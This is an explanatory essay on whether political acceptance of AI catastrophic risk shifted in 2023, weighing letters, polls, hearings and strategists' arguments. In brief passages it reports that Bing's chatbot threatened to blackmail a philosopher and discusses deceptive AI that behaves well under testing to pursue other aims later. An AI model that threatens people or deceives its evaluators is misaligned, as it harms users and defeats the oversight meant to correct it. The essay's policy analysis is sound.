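# Evidence AI risk strategists cited in 2023 that the Overton window had moved

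## What is the Overton window, and what would show that it had moved?

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. In 2023 some people who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence argued that the window had moved in their direction. They were concerned about AI catastrophic risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control through accident, misuse or the AI's own aims. The most extreme part of this is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Before 2023 few politicians had spoken about either. Then US senators held hearings, heads of government made statements, pollsters surveyed the public, newspapers covered the subject extensively, and the British government invited other countries to a summit.

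AI risk strategists are the researchers, funders and advocates who write about how to reduce AI risk and where effort should go. They treated these events as signals, which are observable events or numbers that count as evidence of a change in politics. Judging whether they read the signals correctly requires distinguishing attention from commitment. Attention is time and space that people give to an issue and can easily withdraw. Commitment is an act that is hard to take or to undo, such as passing a law, setting a budget or staffing an office. By December 2026 governments had had more than three years to make commitments, so it is possible to check whether they did.

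### Where the idea came from

Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan, worked out the idea in the mid-1990s. One of the centre's executives recalled in The Detroit News (2025) that Overton wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on bills could still influence policy. He arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line, from least government interference to most, and observed that only one stretch of the line was politically safe at any time. He died in 2003, and his colleagues named the window after him.

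The Mackinac Center illustrates the idea with a range of education policies. At one end, the government has no role in education, and at the other, the federal government controls every school. Virtually no American politician endorses either extreme. Tax-funded school districts, charter schools and regulated private schools fall between them, and a candidate can defend any of these without much fear. The window can slide along the range, widen or narrow. For example, federal law once banned the sale of alcohol, and today almost nobody in office would propose doing so again.

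The Overton window therefore contains policies. Newspapers can cover a subject heavily while every serious measure on it remains too dangerous for a politician to support. Popular usage is much looser (the Detroit News article quotes a claim in GQ about the Overton window of men's footwear), and in 2023 AI safety advocates often spoke of the risk itself entering the window, as if the window held topics. In Overton's sense, the question of whether the window has moved is incomplete without a specific policy. In the same month, it could be safe for a politician to support making companies report their largest training runs but not to support a pause, meaning a halt to training AI models more powerful than existing ones, for a fixed time or until safety is shown.

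The centre's staff also think politicians seldom move the window. Lehman (2009), then the centre's president, wrote that politicians mostly react to what is already acceptable and validate it, and that policy change follows political change, which follows social change. In his view, the most durable policies rest on strong social movements, and Prohibition failed because its movement was too weak to sustain it. Shifts can take decades, as the campaign against drunk driving did after 1980, but they can also happen quickly. In a later interview that the Mackinac Center summarised, Lehman gave the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public suddenly accepted confinement to the home. So the speed of events in 2023 is not an argument against a real shift.

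If Lehman is right, a politician's statement reflects where the window already is. A prime minister who warns about AI has presumably judged that the warning will not lose votes. That is some evidence that voters accept such warnings, but it doesn't show whether the same prime minister thinks it politically safe to restrict an AI company.

The model has a weakness in that it provides no method for finding the window's edges. The Mackinac Center infers that Prohibition was once inside the window from the fact that Congress enacted it. Such reasoning quickly becomes circular, because the window is supposed to explain which policies politicians support, but their support is also the evidence for where the window is. Judging whether the window moved in 2023 therefore requires evidence from outside the model and some account of how political attention usually changes.

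### The events of 2023

Most of the signals followed a short run of events, six of which matter throughout.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use free of charge.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter reached the press a week after its printed date. On 29 March Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures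 by 5 May, and its later count stands at 31,810.
- 29 March 2023: Time publishes an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked since 2001 on how to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, explained that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little.
- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, confirms that he has left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted his reason: he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google.
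- 30 May 2023: the non-profit Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories working in AI at more than 350.

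The pause letter and the extinction statement are different kinds of evidence about the Overton window, because only the letter proposed policies. Besides the pause, its signatories wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. The statement only named a priority, so Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could sign it and keep training models, and a senator could endorse all of it without supporting a single restriction. It was good evidence that eminent people would sign a statement that used the word "extinction", but it could not show that any particular measure had become safe to support.

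### What becomes of a burst of attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a pessimistic five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, a problem exists but the public ignores it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Third, people realise what a solution would cost. Fourth, interest gradually declines. Fifth, the issue gets only occasional attention for a long time. On this account, the alarm of 2023 is only the second stage, and we can infer very little from it about what comes later.

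Downs based his issue-attention cycle on his impression of the environmental movement and measured nothing. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in changes to the structure of the US federal government (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They coded every founding, replacement and abolition of a federal body that they could find between March 1933 and mid-1982, a total of 2,071 events in 16 policy areas. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, but activity did not fall back to its earlier level afterwards. In defence, 3 per cent of the events fell in the 1930s, 61 per cent in the 1940s, and 20, 7 and 9 per cent in the next three decades. Across the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

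Their explanation depends on when people discover the cost, which Downs left vague. If they discover it before the government acts, interest fades and leaves little behind. If they discover it afterwards, an agency already exists, with a legal basis, employees, a budget and perhaps a clientele, and these do not disappear just because the public loses interest. Peters and Hogwood also found that organisational activity peaked with public concern or just after it. This suggests, roughly, that if 2023 was a peak of concern about AI, the offices it produced should date from that year or shortly after. Peters and Hogwood admit that their measure is crude. Governments can move agencies between departments while the work stays the same, and some of the higher activity after each peak may reflect a federal government that was growing anyway.

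In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some problems and leave others. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his answer in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as three separate streams: problems competing for notice, proposals developed by specialists, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. This is easily confused with the Overton window, which is a range on a scale of policies rather than a period of time. People he called policy entrepreneurs spend years preparing a proposal so that it is ready when a policy window opens.

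A policy window can close because a crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges, according to a summary of Kingdon at the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners. The last of these was a real risk in 2023. On the day the pause letter made the news, one of the best-known people in the field explained in Time why he would not sign it.

Later scholars have split Kingdon's window in two. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews this work, including a model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a separate "decision window" determines whether it passes. Proposals face different obstacles in the decision window: vetoes, party discipline and the number of votes. Many issues get a hearing, which belongs to the first window, but never a statute, which belongs to the second. Signé also reports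 a study by Schiff (2024), which found that public attention to AI on social media drew the attention of Congress only when people were discussing the economic side of AI. Public discussion of its ethics had no such effect. Interest in AI evidently does not extend equally to every concern about it, so figures for AI as a whole are not enough to show interest in catastrophic risk.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer the most hopeful account for people who want lasting change. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at once, so communities of specialists handle the rest out of public view, and policy there changes slowly. When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. A burst of attention can break the monopoly. Newcomers arrive, redefine the issue and rewrite the rules, and the institutions they create remain after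 attention fades. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) add that an issue must reach the national agenda for major change to happen, but that reaching it doesn't guarantee change, since reforms often lose their force at the decision stage.

Their example is crime in the United States in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it, and the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem all rose together. (The last of these measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not what they think about it.) Congress passed a major crime law in 1968. The three measures diverged after that year, but federal spending on crime and justice still doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

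In the crime case, Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three measures had driven the others, because each influenced the rest. The signals of 2023 have the same problem. The Center for AI Safety cited an opinion poll in the press release for its extinction statement, and newspapers then reported the statement. Polls, press coverage and hearings may therefore reflect a single wave of alarm and not be three separate pieces of evidence that politics had changed.

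### Guest's "Risk Awareness Moment"

In April 2023, while the pause letter was still collecting signatures, Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities proposed the term "Risk Awareness Moment" for a point after which the relevant audiences are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures against them become possible, though not inevitable. A measure is extreme if it lies far outside the current Overton window, is very burdensome, or both. Guest's example of the first kind was the pause, and his example of the second was something like close monitoring of activity on the world's largest computing clusters.

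The plural "audiences" in the definition matters because different measures require convincing different people. Laboratories could agree among themselves on safety rules even if only their leaders were convinced, but national regulation requires convincing people in government and possibly voters too. Evidence that one group has become alarmed is therefore weak evidence that measures depending on another group have become more feasible. Alarm about one danger also need not extend to another. A public frightened of AI in nuclear weapons systems might support controls on those systems but remain indifferent to the possibility that a more general AI escapes human control.

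Guest then gave reasons why even a fully alarmed government might fail to act. There may not be enough time to build adequate measures. Officials may accept that the danger is real and still judge that the benefits of AI justify it. And countries may fail to reach an agreement. The United States and China, for example, could both prefer that they each limit their training runs, but refuse to do so for fear that the other would cheat. For these reasons, the absence of a law in 2026 does not prove that politicians in 2023 felt unable to support one.

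### Five tests

Each account points to something one can look for in a hearing, a summit or a law.

1. Was the act costly? Political scientists call an act a costly signal when it reveals intent because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to pay for it. For a politician the price may be money, votes, donors or a quarrel with a powerful industry. The test follows from Overton's definition, since a policy is outside the window exactly when supporting it carries a heavy price, and from Downs, whose enthusiasts lose interest once the bill arrives. It also matters who pays. Hinton gave up a post at Google, though a part-time one, as CNN reported, and that is decent evidence of his sincerity. It is no evidence about what a senator could afford to say.

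2. Does it bind anyone? This is the difference between the agenda window and the decision window. A binding act obliges some identifiable person or company to do something, and attaches a consequence to refusal.

3. Did it survive a change of government? An Overton window belongs to a society, and should not close because one leader leaves office. If a policy disappears together with its sponsor, the likelier explanation is that it was the sponsor's own enthusiasm. Britain and the United States have both changed governing party since 2023, so the test has real cases to work on. It needs some care with names. Peters and Hogwood distinguish abolishing an organisation from what they call succession, where a new body replaces the old one and takes on similar problems, and a government that renames an office has not necessarily closed it.

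4. Was it about catastrophic risk, or about AI in general? Schiff's result and Guest's audiences both show why this cannot be assumed. Guest himself pointed to American controls on the export of advanced chips to China as a sign that the US government would take extreme measures on AI. But the motive he gave for those controls was concern about the Chinese military, which is a different worry from losing control of the technology.

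5. How does it compare with the level before 2023? A large number means little without an earlier one. Guest noticed this about the pause letter, which had 1,404 signatures when he wrote. Many of the signatories were not AI researchers, a single machine-learning conference had drawn 30,000 attendees in 2021, and Guest did not know what the academics who signed had thought a year earlier. The chip controls run into the same difficulty, because they date from October 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

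Not every test applies to every signal. People risk nothing by answering a poll, and its results bind no one, so the useful questions for polls are the last two, along with salience. Failing the tests is also weaker evidence than passing them, for the reasons Guest gave.

### A speech and a funded office

Suppose a prime minister warns in a speech that AI could end human civilisation, and the same government sets up an office to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, with its own staff and a multi-year budget.

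| Test | The speech | The office |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | An afternoon, and perhaps some mockery | Money that other departments wanted, and staff who are hard to recruit |
| Binding force | None | Binds the government to pay; binds companies only if a law lets the office demand access to their models |
| Change of government | A successor can forget it without announcing anything | A successor has to fund it, replace it or close it |
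| Subject | Catastrophic risk, in plain words | Depends on the remit, and on what the staff spend their time on |
| Level before 2023 | Requires a search of earlier speeches | Easy to establish from earlier budgets |

The office does better, mainly because it carries on if nobody does anything, whereas the subject of the speech lapses. A minister who wants to get rid of the office has to take a decision that others can see and object to. This explains Peters and Hogwood's figures.

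The speech does better on the fourth test, though, because its subject is clear. An office founded to study catastrophic risk can shift to working on fraud, or to helping domestic companies, while keeping its budget. Some speeches also carry political risk. A leader who promises a named bill by a certain date gives opponents grounds to criticize her if she doesn't deliver it, and one who attacks the AI industry in a country that depends on its investment may soon face consequences.

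A minister under pressure to regulate may fund a research office to avoid a fight with the companies. In that case, the office's budget measures how much the government would spend to avoid a binding law. The budget alone cannot show whether that was the motive. One also has to look at what else the government was being asked to do at the time, and whether it did any of it.

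## Which evidence did AI risk strategists cite in 2023, and what did they infer from it?

Most of the argument over the Overton window in 2023 took place on two websites with overlapping readers. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The people who posted there read one another and cited many of the same events but drew contradictory advice from them, partly because they had begun the year with different expectations of how society would respond to AI.

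### "No fire alarm" and "sleepwalk bias"

The best-known pessimist was Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In October 2017, he published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (MIRI, *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let smoke in. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

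Yudkowsky thought people in such a room are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that there would be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Experts judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard, so people could dispute any sign that AGI was close. In a reply, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts took his claim to be that no development in AI will prove the problem so clearly that alarm becomes "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing" (Grace, 2021).

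Yudkowsky also made predictions that we can compare with 2023. He expected that any general panic would be unrelated to how near AGI was and would focus on relatively trivial dangers. A Hollywood film might set it off. He also proposed a "law of continued failure", which says that institutions handling a problem very badly will not start handling it well because of one more warning.

A year earlier, Schubert (2016) had taken the opposite view in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, arguing that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. His examples included Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution, and the predictions of computer failures at the start of the year 2000. He suggested that forecasters make this mistake because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond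 to it, and because they often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts.

Schubert claimed only that this bias was one reason to be less pessimistic. Readers replied with examples of disasters that happened despite warnings, such as the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. One reader noted that showing that the bias exists would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect.

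*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) recounts a 2022 exchange over these two expectations. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had written a story about the coming decades in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills, whereas the harm in the story came from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year, so the public would expect worse to follow.

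### March: permission to speak

On 23 March 2023, just before the pause letter reached the press, LessWrong user Akash published *The Overton Window widens* for people who believed that AI might overpower humanity but were nervous about saying so. The post listed articles in outlets such as The New York Times, Time and Vox, warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, statements by the heads of AI laboratories, and two poll results. Akash compiled the list by searching for about an hour and asking friends. Akash inferred that AI risk was becoming mainstream and would probably become more so, and advised readers to remember this when judging how strange they would sound.

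The list shows that someone who raised the subject in 2023 could point to respected people who had also raised it. It is much weaker evidence that anything had changed, because Akash was looking for supporting examples and had no count from an earlier year to compare them with. Some of the examples were also old. The Hawking article dates from 2014, as Akash noted, and Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post. Gates, in the passage Akash quoted, wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. A co-author of one of the Time articles commented that Hawking, Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been warning people for nearly a decade, and that this had not been enough to change common opinion.

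In the comments, a reader who collected politicians' reactions was not aware of any American policymaker who had discussed existential risk from AI. The closest examples were Representative Ted Lieu, who had called for a dedicated AI agency, and Senator Chris Murphy, who had tweeted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and then had to defend himself against people who said this was wrong.

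Other readers doubted that a wider Overton window would help. One asked what a frightened government could do about AGI, since there was no obvious equivalent to the lockdowns, masks and vaccines used in the pandemic. Another had supported AI safety when it meant research, but feared that it was turning into opposition to progress, with results like those of the campaign against nuclear power.

About a week later, someone on LessWrong opened a discussion called *Widening Overton Window*. By then, strategists could also cite coverage of the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in Time and his appearance on a popular podcast, remarks about AI by several members of Congress, and a White House briefing at which a Fox News reporter asked what the president was doing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The thread was meant for discussing how to "capitalize on this sudden attention".

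Several participants expected the attention to fade. One remembered that public discussion of COVID-19 had been fairly reasonable between February and April 2020 and then became partisan, and thought the chance for a real conversation about AI might not last either. Another predicted that Congress would pass something useless and forget the subject once the shock of GPT wore off, and urged anyone with credentials or a publicity budget to use them before the 2024 election dominated public attention. In terms of Downs's issue-attention cycle, they were in the second stage, when the public becomes alarmed about a problem, and were planning for the fourth, when interest declines.

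### May: was this the fire alarm?

In early May, Greg Colbourn wrote on the EA Forum that the fire alarm was now sounding. His evidence was the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in Time, Hinton's resignation from Google, and senior British MPs' call for an AI summit. The Time article affected him most. He wrote that he cried when he read it because it had finally become acceptable to say publicly what one really thought about extinction. He expected a mainstream movement to overtake effective altruists soon, and took the pandemic as proof that public opinion can change abruptly.

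Colbourn believed that humanity might have only months left to act, so he called for a global moratorium on AGI, with strict limits on the computing power and data developers could use. He also wanted governments to control AI chips the way they control uranium. He advised newcomers to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to consider campaigning instead. He was selling a significant fraction of his own assets to fund the effort.

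On 4 May he added to the post that there was basically one paper on how to regulate a pause, possibly because everyone else had thought the idea too far outside the Overton window. If so, the window also affects the supply of proposals. Specialists don't spend months drafting a policy they think no government could adopt, so when the mood changes, there is no ready proposal, which Kingdon's policy window requires.

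Yudkowsky's essay held up better in 2023 than Colbourn's announcement suggests. Its main claim was that no sign would produce common knowledge that AGI was near and that it was time to act. The events of 2023 made it easier to talk about the danger, but experts still disagreed about how close it was and what to do about it. His prediction about panics did badly, because real AI systems set off the alarm and much of it concerned human extinction.

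The extinction statement hid some of this disagreement among its signatories. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to push a "menu of 30 potential interventions". *Q&A* (2023), in the Columbia Journalism Review, explained that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction and that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

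### Too much success, too soon

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thought the campaign might have succeeded too early. In a mid-2023 EA Forum post, he cited the prominent scientists and company heads who had signed statements and the political leaders who had promised to take the issue seriously. Laypeople he spoke to often came away from the news coverage believing extinction was a few years off. He could not rule that out, but his own guess was closer to 15 to 40 years.

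He then imagined 2028, assuming his guess is right. In this scenario, AI has brought the expected benefits and the harms that AI ethics researchers had emphasised, but nothing near a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 looks silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources, came to look to many people. Politicians who staked their reputations on the alarm feel foolish. But the really dangerous period is only beginning, and the people whose cooperation is now essential remember 2023 as a false alarm.

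Ó hÉigeartaigh did not conclude that the campaign had been a mistake. He advised its supporters to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade. He warned them not to celebrate a victory that might be reversed within five years, or to assume that everyone now agreed with them, since he thought most AI researchers probably did not. He also urged them not to antagonise AI ethics researchers, who might soon look like the ones who had been right, and to work with them on shared aims such as outside evaluation, licensing and legal liability.

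The first reader to reply said that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that nobody would accuse the campaigners of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought personal assistants, AI companions and automation would keep the public uneasy even if research stalled.

A third reader disagreed with both, arguing that if systems were impressive, people would be benefiting from AI without seeing large-scale harm. They would then be less willing to believe in the risk and would blame the "doomers" for having slowed down something wonderful. The reader thought that if people did turn against AI, it would probably be over jobs and misinformation, and that backlash might not make the most advanced systems any safer. These readers disagreed about whether using a powerful technology every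 day makes people more or less afraid of it, but nobody in the exchange had data on that, and the year in Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario has not yet arrived.

He was right about the hostility between the two camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, a December 2023 paper, described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most worried about AI's present effects on society and people most worried about future systems, and argued that the pause letter had exposed it.

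Some critics agreed that the window had moved. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote on 30 May that this was the year in which extinction risk "went mainstream". Like the forum authors, they cited media and government attention, noting that leading publications had covered the risk, Downing Street had invoked it, and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. But they saw this as a distraction, and argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. One of the Time articles on Akash's list reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened to blackmail Seth Lazar, a philosopher, which suggests that coverage of frightening chatbots did not always reflect support for the extinction argument.

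### Elmore's case for campaigning

In September the EA Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists Holly Elmore's contribution, *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, under 20 September. Her main evidence was the release of ChatGPT and a recent YouGov poll in which large majorities were worried about extinction and wanted AI developers to slow down. She inferred that AI risk had entered the Overton window and that the public was ready to hear about it.

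Elmore thought this made new tactics available. She distinguished an "inside game", working within institutions such as AI companies and government offices, from an "outside game", putting pressure on them from outside. AI safety had relied almost entirely on the inside game. She argued that this had been sensible while the public dismissed the subject as science fiction, but that it no longer was.

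Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement, in which she had worked. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, can welcome an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods while another group, the Humane League, campaigns against the same company. Companies make voluntary commitments when the alternative looks worse to them, and radical groups provide that alternative. She thought a public demand for a pause would similarly make licensing or compulsory testing look moderate, even if the pause never happened.

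Elmore preferred a pause to other demands because it is simple to explain, is hard to misinterpret, and would shift the burden of proving safety to AI companies. She thought ordinary regulation could also help by being slow. US law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects in advance, and Elmore cited an estimate that the average federal assessment takes 3.4 years. She considered a delay of that length a godsend if AI could become an existential danger within five years, as some experts believed.

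Elmore worried most that AI would become a partisan issue. If Donald Trump announced that he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, his opponents might start supporting faster development just to oppose him. The only way she saw to prevent this was to build a broad coalition, and she thought AI would become partisan whatever she did.

One reader drew the opposite conclusion from the political signals. Congress was having sensible bipartisan discussions, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had spoken of existential risk, the United Nations had raised the subject and Britain was preparing a summit. The reader wanted to protect this momentum from protesters, and asked whether Microsoft's executives would have signed the extinction statement if protests against AI companies had begun six months earlier. Elmore replied that confrontation sometimes works where nothing else does,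 though she ruled out violence and said there was no hurry, because so far even the blandest campaign would shift the window. An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory objected that public pressure would lead companies to put their effort into their image instead of doing good.

Elmore followed her own advice. When The Inside View interviewed her later that year (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*), she was running the campaign group Pause AI in the US and had organised two protests, one against Meta's decision to release its models openly.

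### Was a pause bad politics?

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, accepted much of Elmore's concern about AI but rejected her slogan. He wrote that Britain's most effective anti-building organisation calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and that in the 1940s it helped shape a planning system under which builders need permission that officials grant infrequently and often with onerous conditions. Its members ask for affordable homes and protected habitats, which are hard to argue against. On 23 October Clare proposed that AI campaigners similarly demand safety audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports, compensation for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and a requirement that companies prove their models are safe.

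In his first version, Clare described these as rules that "ostensibly" aimed to prevent harm, and observed that they might stop developers from building AI systems for a while. He revised the post the next day to say that this was not about pausing AI and that people worried about AI wanted safe progress. The revision was prudent, because opponents of AI regulation could have quoted the original as proof that safety rules were really meant to pause AI.

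Readers who sided with Elmore questioned the analogy because housing involves no geopolitical rivalry and construction companies are much weaker than AI companies. They also pointed out that the successful campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had opposed those technologies openly. One reader argued that Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025 had made a target of 2050 seem moderate. Elmore had already answered part of the objection by arguing that "regulate AI" can mean many incompatible things, and that the more complicated a demand is, the more easily others can distort it as it becomes law.

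Clare and Elmore disagreed less than it seemed, because both wanted companies to prove their systems safe. Clare took the window as given and looked for the toughest demand that would fit inside it, while Elmore wanted to shift the window by demanding something outside it. Lehman's theory that social change precedes political change supports Elmore's decision to address the public, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will move quickly. In 2026, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* raised the objection again, calling a pause bad politics and denying that the growing support for it would last.

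Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, was more hesitant. In *We’re Not Ready*, posted on 27 October 2023, he wrote that a moratorium could do some good, partly because it would send other countries a strong signal that the threat was serious. But he would consider a pause bad if it relied on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, was patchily enforced, and didn't affect hardware or algorithms. He had not decided whether to campaign for any particular policy. He also wrote that there might turn out to be much more agreement with his views "than there currently seems to be", so he did not yet think that the argument was won.

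### Barnett's case that regulation would come anyway

President Biden signed an executive order on AI three days later. On 1 November, during the British summit, Barnett argued that events that year had refuted what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the belief that society would ignore the danger from AI, or do little about it, unless people from the AI risk community intervened dramatically. He cited the order, the summit, the extinction statement, the pause letter, congressional hearings that discussed legislation, and the press coverage. All of this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had almost no effect on the economy. The timing also suggested to him that progress in language models had caused the reaction, with little help from effective altruists.

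Barnett traced the mistaken assumption to a scenario for the arrival of AGI that Yudkowsky had described in a 2011 debate, in which a small team works in a basement until its program becomes clever enough to improve itself, and everything is over within weeks or hours. In that scenario, the public has nothing to react to. Barnett expected AI to improve noticeably over years, which would give people time to study its failures, and he expected rules to become stricter as they did. This disagreement is perhaps the main crux between him and the pessimists. If the dangerous step is sudden, a good public response to chatbots is little evidence of whether society will respond in time.

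Barnett advised his readers to assume that substantial regulation was coming and to work on its quality. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a warning. Congress passed it with strong support from both parties, but its ban on bypassing digital locks may have discouraged cryptography research around the world. He distrusted broad public campaigns for the same reason, fearing they would produce hasty rules. In September he had written that ideas that seemed absurd at the time, possibly including an indefinite pause, might become mainstream as AI advanced.

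Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any system of tests that a deceptive AI could not fool, meaning one that behaves well during testing so that it can pursue other aims later. Barnett put the probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90 per cent, or 75 to 94 per cent if transformative AI arrived before then. The measures he had in mind included testing models in simulated environments, training a second model as a lie detector, and inspecting a model's internal workings. He did not claim that any of them would be foolproof, so the United States could adopt such requirements without making people much safer.

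Others were just as impressed by Biden's order. Aaron Bergman called it "99th-percentile-in-2018 good", meaning that in 2018 he would have put the chance of a federal response at least this good at about 1 per cent. David Manheim said he felt the same way, though he still thought failure very possible. Schubert replied that if people were this surprised, their models of the world had been seriously wrong.

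Schubert's conclusion is fair, but a percentile of this kind measures how surprised the forecasters were, and someone who expected governments to do nothing will find almost any action extraordinary. The order also had the weakness that Karnofsky had just described, and Biden's successor revoked it in January 2025.

Readers of Barnett's post raised two objections to his inference. The first was that the attention had depended on researchers in the field, who had spent years making the arguments respectable, so that Hinton and Bengio had something credible to read when they became worried. If those researchers stopped, politicians might lose interest or make worse decisions. The second was a request for a base rate of how often bursts of political talk had soon led to real action. The reader who asked was worried that governments would delay and dilute their measures, turn them towards lesser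 risks, and then move on to the next crisis. Barnett had given plausible reasons why governments would follow through, but neither he nor anyone else in the discussion had such a base rate.

The evidence grew more substantial between March, when Akash could cite only articles, remarks and polls, and November, when Barnett could cite an executive order and an intergovernmental summit. None of these strategists could yet cite a statute. Their advice depended more on what they expected to happen next than on which events they cited.

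| Author and date | News coverage and public figures | Letters and expert warnings | Politicians and governments | Polls | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, *The Overton Window widens*, 23 March | Newspaper and magazine articles; Gates, Musk, Hawking | Statements by heads of AI laboratories | None | Two results | Speak openly |
| *Widening Overton Window*, late March | Coverage of the pause letter; Yudkowsky in Time and on a podcast | Pause letter | Members of Congress; a question at the White House | None | Use the attention before it fades |
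| Colbourn, early May | Articles in Time | Pause letter; Hinton's resignation | British MPs' call for a summit | None | Campaign for a global moratorium at once |
| Lazar and colleagues, 30 May | Leading publications | Warnings by AI technologists | Downing Street; a White House document | None | Attend to the people who control AI |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh, mid-2023 | Urgent tone of the coverage | Statements by scientists and company heads | Leaders' promises to examine the issue | None | Admit uncertainty; prepare for a backlash |
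| Elmore, 20 September | Release of ChatGPT | None | None | YouGov poll | Campaign publicly for a pause |
| Barnett, 1 November | Widespread coverage of language models | Pause letter; extinction statement | Hearings; Biden's order; British summit | None | Improve the regulation that is coming anyway |

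## What did the Senate hearings show?

Barnett counted congressional hearings among his reasons for expecting serious regulation. In 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the two hearings most relevant to catastrophic risk. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Official transcripts of both hearings record what the senators were worried about and which policies they were willing to support.

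### 16 May: Altman's worst fear

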